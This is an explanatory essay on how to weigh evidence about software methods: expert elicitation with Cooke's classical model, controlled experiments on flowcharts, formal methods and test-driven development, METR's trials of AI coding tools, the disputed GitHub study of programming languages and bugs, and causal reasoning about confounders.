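Sometimes a decision cannot wait for better evidence. Suppose a railway company must decide whether to buy a tool that searches signalling software for faults, and wants to know how many of every 100 serious faults it would find. The company could ask experts by a set procedure that also tests how well they judge their own uncertainty. The best-known procedure is Roger Cooke's classical model, which investigators have used, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in nuclear safety, civil aviation and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. It works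 as follows:

1. Each expert, working alone, gives a low value that the true number has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The low and high values form a 90 per cent interval.
2. The experts answer test questions in the same form. The analyst knows the true values and the experts do not. Here the questions might come from unpublished trials of similar tools.
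3. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score, which is high if the true values fall inside and outside the intervals about as often as they should.
4. The analyst gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get a weight, usually setting it to zero if calibration is too poor, and averages the experts' probability distributions for the real question using these weights.

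For calibration, the three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. Call these shares $p_i$, and call the shares actually observed over $N$ test questions $s_i$. The calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\right),$$

which is approximately the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. ($\chi^2_3$ is a standard statistical distribution with three degrees of freedom.) The information score for one question is $\sum p_i \ln (p_i/r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the fraction of a wide background range that the expert's $i$-th range covers. The analyst averages it over the questions.

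Take an expert whose 90 per cent intervals contain only 5 of 10 true values. If she were well calibrated, the probability of 5 or fewer would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.9^k\, 0.1^{10-k} \approx 0.0016,$$

or about 0.16 per cent. Bad luck is a poor explanation. Exactly five is about 165 times more probable if her intervals really capture half of the true values than if they capture 90 per cent.

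Cooke's score is less severe with so few questions, because it is approximate and considers all four ranges. If 2, 3, 2 and 3 of her ten true values fell in the four ranges, in order, she would score about 0.014. A colleague with five values in each of the two middle ranges would score 0.55 and get about forty times her weight if their information scores were equal. Narrower intervals would hardly help her, since halving their width adds only about 0.6 to the information score.

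Ten questions are enough to detect severe overconfidence, but not mild overconfidence. An expert whose "90 per cent" intervals contain the true value only 80 per cent of the time will still get eight or more right about two times in three.

Researchers disagree about whether weighting improves the final answer. Rae and Alexander recount a dispute between Cooke and two critics, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who argued that test questions mostly reward skill at expressing probabilities. Someone who knows little about signalling but states suitably wide intervals could outweigh a specialist who is closer to the truth but overconfident. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that he saw no reason why good calibration on the test questions would not carry over to the real one. A researcher quoted in Pursuit's *Harnessing the power of experts* goes further, saying that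 past performance on similar questions is the only guide to how well a person will judge an unknown fact.

A plain average, which gives every expert the same weight, is a strong alternative to weighting experts differently. Suppose the tool would really find 50 faults in 100, and two experts guess 40 and 80. Their errors are 10 and 30, or 20 on average, but the mean of their guesses is 60, which is wrong by only 10. The mean does better because the guesses lie on either side of the truth. If the experts had guessed 60 and 80, the mean would be 70, with an error of 20, the same as the experts' average error. Robert Clemen's 1989 review of two decades of forecasting research concluded that equal weights were often the best choice. More elaborate methods have even less support. Rae and Alexander mention more than thirty papers that combine expert opinions about maritime accidents in networks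 of probabilities, none with evidence of greater accuracy.

The plain average seems the better default. Weighting makes most sense when the test questions closely resemble the real question, as questions about trials of similar tools would here. There may be no such questions for the probability of a catastrophic signalling failure.

### Expert estimates about AI

The same difficulty affects estimates of the probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe. There are no earlier cases to count, experts disagree about the mechanisms, and feedback might come too late to help. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such forecasts are highly misleading, because people tend to trust a number more than a verbal judgement even when no sound method produced it. An estimate of 10 per cent over a few decades would make the risk a top priority for society.

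In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters answered questions of this kind and debated their answers. Ezra Karger, who helped run it, discusses the results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He defends the exercise on the grounds that politicians and officials already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them, though he does not think forecasting alone can settle such hard problems. This is a good reason to ask experts for explicit numbers, which others can then compare and criticise. Explicit numbers can still be wrong, however, and a superforecaster's record on events a year ahead is weak evidence of skill at predicting an unprecedented event decades away.

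Long-range forecasts can take decades to score. *Long range subjective probability* returns to questions about national borders and nuclear weapons that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to specialists in 1988 and 1997. Researchers could not score all the answers until 2022.

Forecasts of AI progress over the next year or two are easier to check. The programmers in METR's trial expected too much of AI, and Kelley expected too little before the Bun port. Two errors are too few to show how well practitioners forecast. That would take a record of many forecasts with stated probabilities, all written down beforehand and all scored. A forecaster with a good record of that kind would deserve weight on next year's test results, but not automatically on whether a safeguard will hold against a more capable model. A laboratory could start to build a record on safeguards by asking its experts to predict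 the result of every safety test before running it. The experts would get the prompt feedback they usually lack, on questions close to those the laboratory needs answered.

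## What have controlled experiments on software methods shown?

Controlled experiments can correct mistaken beliefs about a technique, but several experiments on software have contradicted each other. In the 1970s programmers often documented a program with a flowchart, a diagram of boxes and arrows showing the order of its steps. The main alternative was pseudocode, which lists the same steps in structured English. Ben Shneiderman and his colleagues found in an experiment that flowcharts did not help programmers understand a program any better than pseudocode. According to Fenton and colleagues, software engineers then shunned flowcharts, and textbooks almost always used pseudocode. Some years later David Scanlan found in his own experiment that flowcharts were clearly better than pseudocode.

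Shneiderman's team scored people's answers, whereas Scanlan measured how long people took to understand an algorithm and to change it accurately. Given plenty of time, two groups can get similar scores even if one has to work much longer. Scanlan also tested structured flowcharts, which follow stricter rules, so his result may not apply to flowcharts in general. Fenton and colleagues thought he had exposed real flaws in the earlier work, although they called some of his criticisms controversial. Textbook writers had also read too much into Shneiderman's result, because finding no difference means little unless the experiment had good statistical power.

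Structured programming has a similar history. It builds programs from a few standard patterns, such as loops and choices, instead of arbitrary jumps. Harlan Mills, one of its best-known advocates, claimed that a program reported as 90 per cent done would need only 10 per cent more effort if the team had used the technique properly, and possibly another 90 per cent if it had not. Iris Vessey and Ron Weber reviewed the published experiments and judged the evidence "equivocal", which they blamed on "poor theory, poor hypothesis, and poor methodology".

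Poor theory can lead to a bad experiment, because an experimenter needs some idea of why a technique works to know what to vary. A structured program may have fewer jumps, a clearer layout and shorter sections than an unstructured one. If one experimenter changes all three and another changes only the jumps, they may get different results, and both will report them as results about structured programming.

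Experiments on inspections, in which people read through code or documents to look for faults, have given more consistent results. In 1994, Fenton and colleagues wrote that one of the few consensus views in the field was that inspections were the cheapest and most effective way of finding faults. They added that the figures they had seen did not distinguish between kinds of fault. Adams found at IBM that most faults rarely cause failures, so an inspection might find many faults and still do little to improve reliability.

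### Six teams against eleven

Researchers have run few experiments of any kind on formal methods. In one by Peter Naur, which Fenton and colleagues describe, people who used a formal notation often made more errors. Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson reported the opposite in *Formal Methods Application* (2002). They compared undergraduates who had taken courses in formal methods with others who had not. For homework, the students, working mostly in pairs, wrote a program to simulate a lift. All six teams trained in formal methods wrote programs that passed a set of six tests, but only five of the eleven control teams did.

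Sobel and Clarkson did not report a significance test for this difference, but it is easy to calculate one. Fisher's exact test starts from the fact that six of the seventeen teams failed. If the technique made no difference and the groups were random, those failures could have fallen on any six teams with equal probability. The probability that all six would fall among the eleven control teams is

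$$\frac{\binom{11}{6}}{\binom{17}{6}} = \frac{462}{12{,}376} \approx 0.037 .$$

A two-sided test also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as improbable. These are the 67 arrangements in which five or six of the failures fall on the formal teams. Adding them brings the total to 529 out of 12,376, or about 0.043. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the technique makes no difference. It is just below the conventional limit of 0.05.

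The result is fragile. In a companion paper, Sobel gave the number of formal teams as four, which would make the p-value about 0.10. Clarkson later said that six was correct, but if one of those six had failed, the p-value would have been about 0.30.

The main problem is that the students had chosen their own group, so their ability and motivation may be confounders. A much smaller p-value would not have solved this. Suppose that formal methods raise a volunteer team's chance of passing to 95 per cent. If the same volunteers would otherwise have passed about 45 per cent of the time, like the control teams, then six passes out of six are nearly 90 times more probable if the technique works than if it does nothing. If they were strong students who would have passed 90 per cent of the time anyway, six passes are only about 1.4 times more probable, although the p-value is 0.043 in both cases.

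Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on “Formal Methods Application”*, found several signs that the volunteers were unusual. They had agreed to take two extra courses, and some found the pace "gruelling". On a later test of analytical skill in computer science, they answered 36 per cent more questions correctly than the average final-year student. Most of their training came before that test and may have helped them, but Berry and Tichy doubted that it could explain such a large gap. Sobel and Clarkson had pointed out that the two groups had similar scores on a standard college entrance test, but such a test doesn't measure motivation, and nobody can match groups on every factor that might matter.

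The volunteers also had more teaching than the control group, and extra teaching of any kind might have helped them. They knew they were taking part in a trial, which can make people work harder (the Hawthorne effect). Nobody recorded how the control teams worked. Half the formal teams handed in the optional design diagrams, but none of the control teams did. If the control teams started coding without a plan, the experiment compared formal methods with no planning, and careful planning in ordinary English might have done just as well.

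Berry and Tichy also objected to the measurements. Six tests cover very little of what a lift can do, and the published account did not describe them, so the difference might be due to the choice of tests. Sobel and Clarkson had also not recorded how long the teams worked. Almost any sensible technique can produce a correct program of 129 lines, the average length here, given enough time.

The critics proposed a better design:

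1. Train all the students in formal methods.
2. Just before the task, have an independent person assign teams at random to a formal or an informal version of it.
3. Have the teams work in a supervised laboratory, require a design from every team, and record their time and actions automatically.
4. Generate a large number of random tests and compare each program's output with that of a program known to be good.

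This design would separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the people who like it. But it would only test the use of formal methods on a particular task, so it could not check Sobel and Clarkson's other claim, that years of training in formal methods make people better at solving problems.

Sobel and Clarkson (2003), in *Response to “Comments on ‘Formal methods application’”*, replied that many of the supposed faults were misunderstandings and that others were inherent in an educational experiment. The second point is partly right. A university can't force students to take a course, and Berry and Tichy said they did not blame anyone for the lack of random assignment. But an unavoidable fault still weakens the conclusion. The experiment is at best a reason to run a better one, and few people seem to have done so. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) described strong evidence for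 formal methods as scarce, largely anecdotal and rarely comparative. They gave two examples of comparative studies, Sobel and Clarkson's experiment and the analysis of the CDIS air traffic system.

### Test-driven development

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small automated test first, then writes just enough code to pass it, and repeats this in short cycles. *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008) reported on three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that had used it. Before release, their code had 40 to 90 per cent fewer defects for its size than that of similar projects that had not used test-driven development. Managers estimated that the technique had added 15 to 35 per cent to the initial development time.

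In *An External Replication on the Effects of Test-driven Development* (2016), Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues found no significant difference between test-driven development and writing tests after the code. Their controlled experiment repeated an earlier randomised one that had also failed to support test-driven development. Twenty-one graduate students each used test-driven development on one task and wrote tests after the code on another. To guard against bias, analysts at two other universities examined the data without knowing which technique was which. The p-values were 0.82 for quality, 0.83 for productivity and 0.27 for the amount of testing.

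An experiment of this size could easily miss a real benefit. With 21 people who each try both techniques, a standard test would detect an average improvement of half a standard deviation only about 58 per cent of the time. Finding no significant difference therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.42/0.95, or 0.44, which would reduce the probability that such an improvement exists from one in two to a little under one in three. The students' results are some evidence against the technique, but they do not refute the engineers at Microsoft and IBM.

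Both results may be right, because the studies made different comparisons. The students in the control condition also wrote tests, just later. The industrial teams were compared with other projects, which might have had fewer automated tests, less capable developers or harder code. If most of the benefit comes from having a good set of automated tests, the difference should be large between projects with and without them, and small between students who write the same tests in a different order.

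*A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2017) supports this explanation. The study analysed 82 pieces of work by 39 professionals and recorded how each person had worked. Quality and productivity were higher when people worked in short, steady steps. Whether they wrote the test or the code first had no important influence. The researchers had not assigned people to long or short steps, so perhaps better programmers tend to work in shorter ones. Still, a team that already writes tests in small steps probably has little to gain from writing them first, while a team with hardly any tests could gain a lot by adopting the whole of test-driven development.

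### AI tools and the tasks that went missing

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls METR's first trial the first independent randomised trial in the work it covers. The trial avoided many of the weaknesses of the experiments above, partly because its participants had contributed to their projects for five years on average. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

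Sixteen programmers would be far too few if eight had used AI and eight had not, since one programmer can easily be several times faster than another. Becker and colleagues randomised the tasks instead, about fifteen for each programmer. Before the coin flip, programmers also estimated how long each task would take without AI. The analysis used these estimates to adjust for the size of the task, in essence by fitting

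$$\ln T = \alpha + \beta A + \gamma \ln F + \varepsilon ,$$

where $T$ is the time a task took, $F$ is the programmer's estimate, $A$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it was not, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the time. The relative change in time is $e^{\beta} - 1$, so the slowdown of 19 per cent corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.17. The adjustment isn't needed to make the comparison fair, because random assignment does that. It narrows the confidence interval by removing some of the variation between large and small tasks.

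The programmers had expected AI to help more than it did, but specialists' forecasts were further off. Economists had predicted a time saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent. Participants always knew whether they were allowed to use AI, which would have been a serious weakness if the trial had found the speed-up they hoped for. Because it found a slowdown, a wish to please the researchers is an unlikely explanation.

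The second trial was larger, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, but its results are harder to interpret. By late 2025 many programmers used AI agents, which can work through a task with little supervision, and did not want to work without them. Some refused to take part, although METR paid participants to work on tasks of their own choosing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Others took part but kept some tasks out of the trial. One programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

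For example, suppose that AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and that all the tasks would take equally long without AI. AI then saves 25 per cent of the programmer's time. If the programmer holds back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, it speeds up only a third of the submitted tasks, and a perfectly run trial will find a saving of about 17 per cent. If the programmer holds back all of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no saving.

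Unfinished tasks also make the comparison between submitted tasks less reliable. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task once they had learned that they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up mainly on long tasks, those they finish without AI will be unusually short, and AI will look slower than it is. Working time had also become hard to measure, because programmers often did something else while an agent was busy.

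METR considered several new designs, each with a drawback. Shorter experiments with better pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Researchers could set the tasks themselves so that programmers couldn't hold any back, but the tasks might then be unlike the programmers' own work. They could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Programmers would then be less likely to hold tasks back, but more of the people who rely on AI would refuse to take part, and the experiment would have less statistical power because programmers would no longer be compared with themselves.

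The same thing can happen with any technique that becomes popular. A fair experiment is easiest to run while people are still willing to work without the technique, which is also when they have the least experience with it.

### How good are the experiments overall?

Trials like METR's are unusual. *A Survey of Controlled Experiments in Software Engineering* (Sjøberg, Hannay and colleagues, 2005) covered 5,453 articles from twelve leading journals and conferences between 1993 and 2002. Only 103 articles, or 1.9 per cent, reported a controlled experiment, even though the survey also counted experiments without random assignment. The 113 experiments in these articles had 5,488 participants, of whom 87 per cent were students and 9 per cent professionals. In three-quarters of the experiments, participants worked on software that was from student projects or written for the experiment. A third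 of the experiments involved inspections, so there was even less evidence on most other techniques.

Students are sometimes an adequate substitute for professionals. Seven articles reported experiments with both groups, but only three compared their performance. Professionals did better in one comparison, no better in another, and better on one of three tasks in the third. Even where professionals are better at the task, a technique might help both groups equally, but three comparisons are too few to tell when it does.

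The shortage exists partly because researchers often evaluate a technique without involving programmers. Hanenberg (2010), in *Faith, Hope, and Love*, points out that this is sometimes fine. If a new system runs existing programs faster, timing those programs is enough, because programmers don't have to do anything differently. But a mathematical proof that a new programming language rules out certain errors doesn't show whether people can write good software in it. The language might be so complicated that they make more errors of other kinds.

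The experiments that researchers did run were mostly too small. In *A systematic review of statistical power in software engineering experiments*, Dybå, Kampenes and Sjøberg (2006) estimated that the experiments in the same survey had an average power of 11 per cent for small effects, 36 per cent for medium ones and 63 per cent for large ones. By convention, a medium effect is half a standard deviation, and researchers usually aim for a power of 80 per cent.

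Low power also makes techniques look better than they are. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.5, every experiment of that size that finds a significant benefit will exaggerate it. This may be why *A systematic review of effect size in software engineering experiments* (Kampenes, Dybå and colleagues, 2007) found effects slightly larger than the conventional sizes. The effects could also really be that large, and published averages alone can't show which explanation is right.

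*Incorrect results in software engineering experiments* (2016) reviewed a random sample of 150 experiments published between 2002 and 2013 to estimate how many published results are wrong. About twice as many results were statistically significant as one would expect from experiments with such low statistical power if nobody had selected or adjusted the results. The paper concluded that a high proportion of results are probably incorrect, even on quite conservative assumptions.

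A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of 200 experiments test techniques with a medium effect and half test techniques that do nothing. With a power of 36 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, there will be 36 true positives and 5 false ones, so about 12 per cent of the positive results are wrong. If researchers who find nothing keep trying other measures or leaving out awkward participants, and a quarter of them eventually get a significant result, there will be about 52 true positives and 29 false ones. The number of positive results has then roughly doubled, as in the review, and about 36 per cent of them are wrong.

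But the same doubling could have a less harmful cause. If researchers analysed their data honestly but never published 100 of the 159 negative results, 41 of the remaining 100 results would be positive, and still only 12 per cent of those would be wrong. A reader could trust a typical positive result about as much as before, though anyone who averaged the published results would overestimate how well the techniques work. We can therefore infer from the excess of significant results that some selection took place, but not how many results are false.

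Some direct evidence of the more harmful kind of selection comes from a survey in which more than half of the respondents admitted to each of several questionable practices. Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2020), who cite the survey and interviewed researchers about bias, suggest borrowing blinding from medicine, as the replication on test-driven development did. Its analysts did not know which technique was which, so they could not favour one. Participants can rarely be blinded, since programmers can see which technique they are using.

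### Do short tasks miss the benefits?

The median task took one hour in the experiments for which Sjøberg and colleagues had good records of time, and two hours in those for which they had only rough records. Kitchenham (2007), in *Empirical Paradigm*, argued that such experiments may overlook techniques that are not worth the effort on a small task but are valuable on a large one. Her examples were techniques that add to the work of documentation, project management or quality assurance. She also thought researchers worried too much about using students and too little about unrealistic tasks.

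This is a serious objection. Suppose that it takes ten hours to write a precise specification, which then saves 5 per cent of all later work. It would take 200 hours of later work to recover those ten hours, so a two-hour experiment would make the specification look like a waste of time. Some benefits also depend on events that never occur in a short experiment, such as a new programmer having to change code written by somebody who has left. People also need time to learn, as NASA's teams did with Ada.

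The objection applies to some techniques much more than to others. An inspection in a real company may last an hour or two, so a short experiment can be quite realistic if it uses realistic code. The same is true of a tool that helps people find the cause of a crash. But a negative result from a short experiment is very weak evidence against a specification language or a way of organising a large system.

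It also gives no positive reason to believe in a technique. Anyone who says the benefits appear only after a year still has to show that they do. Without such evidence, the claim is the kind of advocacy that Fenton and colleagues complained about. Advocates could help by stating in advance how large a project has to be before the technique is beneficial, so that others can check the claim.

Experiments with short tasks can also make a technique look better than it is, if it saves its user time but makes more work for others later. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers produced more with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change all grew several times faster than output. AI use was not assigned at random, so other changes may be partly responsible. A trial that measures only how long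 a programmer takes to finish a task would miss these problems even if AI caused all of them.

Kitchenham proposed more studies in industry without random assignment, because she did not think randomised trials could become standard practice in software engineering. She knew of only one randomised trial within real industrial work, an experiment on how companies bid for projects. METR's first trial shows that such experiments are possible for techniques that people can switch on and off from one task to the next. People can't switch a programming language or a company's way of specifying software that easily, so to test one fairly, a researcher would have to assign whole teams at random and follow them for months or years. At the usual cost of software projects, it would be hard to pay for the 20 to 40 teams that Zelkowitz and Wallace thought necessary.

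## Can data from real projects replace experiments?

Software teams keep detailed records of their everyday work, so a researcher can compare hundreds of real projects for less than it would cost to pay a few teams to take part in an experiment. GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, holds the histories of millions of public projects. Each history consists of commits, which are saved sets of changes with a short message from the programmer. These records cover years of work on large programs, which a two-hour experiment cannot cover.

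However, these comparisons are observational, so confounders can distort them. Programmers also wrote the commit messages for their colleagues rather than for researchers, so anyone counting bugs has to guess from the wording which commits fixed one.

### Programming languages on GitHub

In 2014 Baishakhi Ray, Daryl Posnett, Vladimir Filkov and Premkumar Devanbu published *A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub*. They took the 50 projects with the most stars (marks of approval from users) in each of 17 languages and dropped those with fewer than 28 commits, leaving 729 projects with about 1.5 million commits. They counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "error", "bug", "fix" or "issue", which gave them about 566,000 fixes.

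For each combination of project and language, a regression then predicted the expected number of bug fixes, $\mu$:

$$\ln \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(\text{commits}) + \beta_2 \ln(\text{age}) + \beta_3 \ln(\text{size}) + \beta_4 \ln(\text{developers}) + \lambda .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the difference between a language and the average when the other four factors are equal. For C++ it was 0.23, and $e^{0.23}$ is about 1.26, so C++ code had 26 per cent more bug fixes than average. Eleven of the 17 languages differed significantly from the average, and functional languages, which build programs mainly from mathematical functions, seemed to do better than the rest. Ray's team called the effects small. Language accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in bug fixes, far less than the number of commits did.

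Many readers ignored this caution. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2019) looked at how later papers cited the result. Four papers described it as a correlation, and 26 described it as an effect of the language.

### What the reproduction found

Berger's team first tried to reproduce the results using the original data and part of the code, both supplied by Ray's team. They confirmed ten of the eleven associations. They also reproduced the result about functional languages, but they thought several languages were in the wrong class, and moving them changed two of the five results. They could not reproduce the analyses of application areas and bug types, because code was missing and the counts of bug types did not match the published ones.

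They then checked the data itself. Some commits labelled as TypeScript dated from 2003, years before the language existed. Ray's team had identified languages by file names, and files ending in ".ts" can also contain translations of a program's text into other human languages. Only 16 of the 41 "TypeScript" projects contained any TypeScript. V8, the largest JavaScript project in the data, is written mostly in C++. The data left out nearly all its C++ code but included its tests, which are in JavaScript, so the study attributed bugs in C++ to JavaScript. Eighteen projects were variants of Bitcoin that shared some of their history, so the same fixes were counted several times. About 20 per cent of all commits were missing, including 80 per cent of those in Perl.

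The keyword search was the most serious problem. Ten professional developers checked a sample of 400 commits, with three of them voting on each. They judged that 36 per cent of the commits labelled as bug fixes had not fixed a bug. One had only replaced tabs with spaces, and another concerned "infix" operators, which the search matched because the word contains "fix". Of the commits that the search had not labelled as fixes, they judged that 11 per cent were fixes.

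Berger's team corrected for this by assuming that these two error rates were the same everywhere. Suppose the search labels 40 of every 100 commits as fixes in one language and 30 in another, a ratio of 1.33. The corrected numbers are

$$40 \times 0.64 + 60 \times 0.11 = 32.2 \quad\text{and}\quad 30 \times 0.64 + 70 \times 0.11 = 26.9,$$

and the ratio falls to 1.20. But a different assumption gives the opposite result. The same error rates imply that the search caught about 77 per cent of all real fixes and mislabelled about 19 per cent of other commits. If those are the percentages that stay the same from language to language, the true ratio in this example is about 1.9. Neither assumption is safe, since the share of false fixes was 80 per cent in one project and 10 per cent in another.

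The team also corrected for the number of comparisons. If none of the 16 languages makes a difference, the probability that at least one will look significant at the 5 per cent level is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56 per cent. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. After all the corrections, four languages remained significant. The table shows the published coefficients as percentages above or below the average.

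| Language | Original study | After cleaning the data | After correcting the labels | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | +26% | +26% | +17% | Yes |
| Objective-C | +20% | +15% | +11% | No |
| C | +16% | +12% | +8% | No |
| PHP | +16% | +11% | +7% | No |
| Python | +11% | +8% | +6% | No |
| JavaScript | +6% | +3% | +3% | No |
| Ruby | −14% | −14% | −8% | Yes |
| Haskell | −21% | −21% | −11% | Yes |
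| Scala | −24% | −22% | −12% | No |
| Clojure | −25% | −27% | −14% | Yes |
| TypeScript | −35% | Removed | Removed | No |

Cleaning the data barely changed most of the larger estimates. They shrank mainly because of the label correction, which depends on a doubtful assumption. Even so, the surviving results give little support to the popular reading of the study, that functional languages with strict type checking are best. Haskell fits that description, but Clojure checks types only while a program runs, and Ruby is not a functional language.

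### The rebuttal

Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, argued that the critics had largely confirmed their work. A revised version of the study, published in 2017, had already corrected most of the TypeScript error and listed only nine languages. Ray and colleagues thought the Bonferroni correction was far too strict. Seven of the nine languages remained significant in the cleaned data under a milder correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Ray and colleagues also reread 12 of the supposed false fixes and considered ten real.

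Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) replied in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* that the choice of correction affected only one language, Ruby. Both sides have a point, because they used different significance levels. With the milder correction, seven languages remain statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. At the 1 per cent level, which Berger's team preferred, five remain with the milder correction and four with Bonferroni.

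Berger's team made the stronger case about labels. Ray's team defended its labelling with an accuracy figure of 84 per cent, but that figure measured how well they had sorted bug fixes into types, not how well they had found them. Of 197 commits, the developers had rejected 71 as bug fixes. Berger's team published all 71 and disagreed with the developers about only six.

Both teams agreed that the effects were small and that there might be none, so the argument over significance matters less than it may seem. Neither team could rule out that different kinds of people and projects use different languages.

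### Why assumptions have to come first

A causal diagram makes such alternatives explicit. The researcher writes down every relevant factor and draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. For the GitHub study, one arrow would run from language to bugs. Another would run from the kind of software to language, because people who write operating systems often have to use C or C++. A third would run from the kind of software to bugs, because operating systems are hard to get right.

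Suppose that systems software needs 50 per cent more bug fixes than other software, whatever the language, and that it makes up 70 per cent of C++ projects but 30 per cent of the others. C++ projects would then have

$$\frac{1 + 0.5 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{1.35}{1.15} \approx 1.17$$

times as many fixes even if the language made no difference. That is the whole of the surviving effect. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias, and Furia and Torkar (2025) devote *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* to the problem.

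A diagram also shows which recorded factors not to adjust for. If a concise language reduces bugs by making programs shorter, program size is one of these factors, like the number of developers in the Windows Vista study. Selecting projects by their stars can also mislead. If a project can get stars either by using a fashionable language or by working well, starred projects in unfashionable languages will tend to work better than those in fashionable ones, even if language has no effect on quality.

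In *Towards Causal Analysis of Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2023), Furia, Torkar and Feldt applied causal diagrams to results from Code Jam, a programming contest run by Google. The choice of programming language mattered little compared with other factors, but causal and purely predictive analyses of the same data gave considerably different answers. Their earlier paper, *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021), reanalysed the GitHub data as Ray's team had collected it. Better statistics can describe the uncertainty in such data more fully, but they can't restore missing commits or show why a team chose its language.

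The choice of what to adjust for can even reverse a result. Suppose that 100 projects use formal specification and 100 do not, and that a researcher records which ones have a serious failure in their first year:

| | With the technique | Without the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Hard projects | 40 of 80 fail (50%) | 12 of 20 fail (60%) |
| Easy projects | 1 of 20 fails (5%) | 8 of 80 fail (10%) |
| All projects | 41 of 100 fail (41%) | 20 of 100 fail (20%) |

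Among both hard and easy projects, those that used the technique failed less often. Their overall failure rate was still double that of the other projects, because teams used the technique mostly on hard projects. If difficulty is the only confounder, we can estimate how many of the 200 projects would fail with and without the technique. If all of them used it, half of the 100 hard projects and 5 per cent of the 100 easy ones would fail, or 55 in total. If none used it, 70 would fail.

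The same numbers could also describe classes labelled "complicated code" and "simple code" instead of "hard" and "easy". If the projects were alike at the start and the technique itself made the code complicated, the overall comparison would be the right one, and the technique would really double the failure rate. The table would look the same in both situations, so a researcher has to know whether the difference between the classes came before the choice of technique or resulted from it.

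### AI-assisted coding and the choice of outcome

Two studies from 2026 handle self-selection more carefully and show how much the answer also depends on what researchers measure. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The measure of productivity was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes for the main program, usually for colleagues to review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

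The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI, because other things changed at the company in the same period. Comparing AI users with non-users would not have measured AI's effect much better, since the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they adopted it.

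He and colleagues therefore compared changes in output. Suppose a developer's output rises by 50 per cent after they adopt AI, while the output of colleagues whose AI use did not change rises by 20 per cent. The estimated effect is 1.5/1.2, a gain of 25 per cent. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of lasting differences between people. It assumes that without AI the adopters' output would have changed in the same proportion as their colleagues' did. The adopters' output had not been growing faster than their colleagues' in the months before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption. But if keen developers adopted AI and started working harder in the same month, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of the harder work.

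Their preferred estimate was that developers produced 1.46 times as much with AI by April 2026. The gain at adoption was only about 12 per cent. The rest came from output tending to rise with accumulated use, which He and colleagues warn could partly reflect productive people using AI more. Two other methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent. Neither estimate was significant at the 5 per cent level, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time. The evidence that AI raised the number of pull requests is therefore fairly good, but the size of the increase is uncertain. In older code, the gain was small and not significant, which is consistent with the slowdown that METR's first trial found in mature projects.

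As the number of pull requests rose, each reviewer had to handle twice as many, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed about the same, but this surrogate measure can miss faults nobody has noticed yet.

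Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and measured output at several stages. They matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to two coding tools without AI and found very small effects. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, they estimated these increases:

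| Outcome | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The same tools increased coding activity by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. The number of new apps rose by varying amounts in four software marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase. A company that counted commits would therefore think AI had nearly tripled its output, but might see no benefit if it counted users instead.

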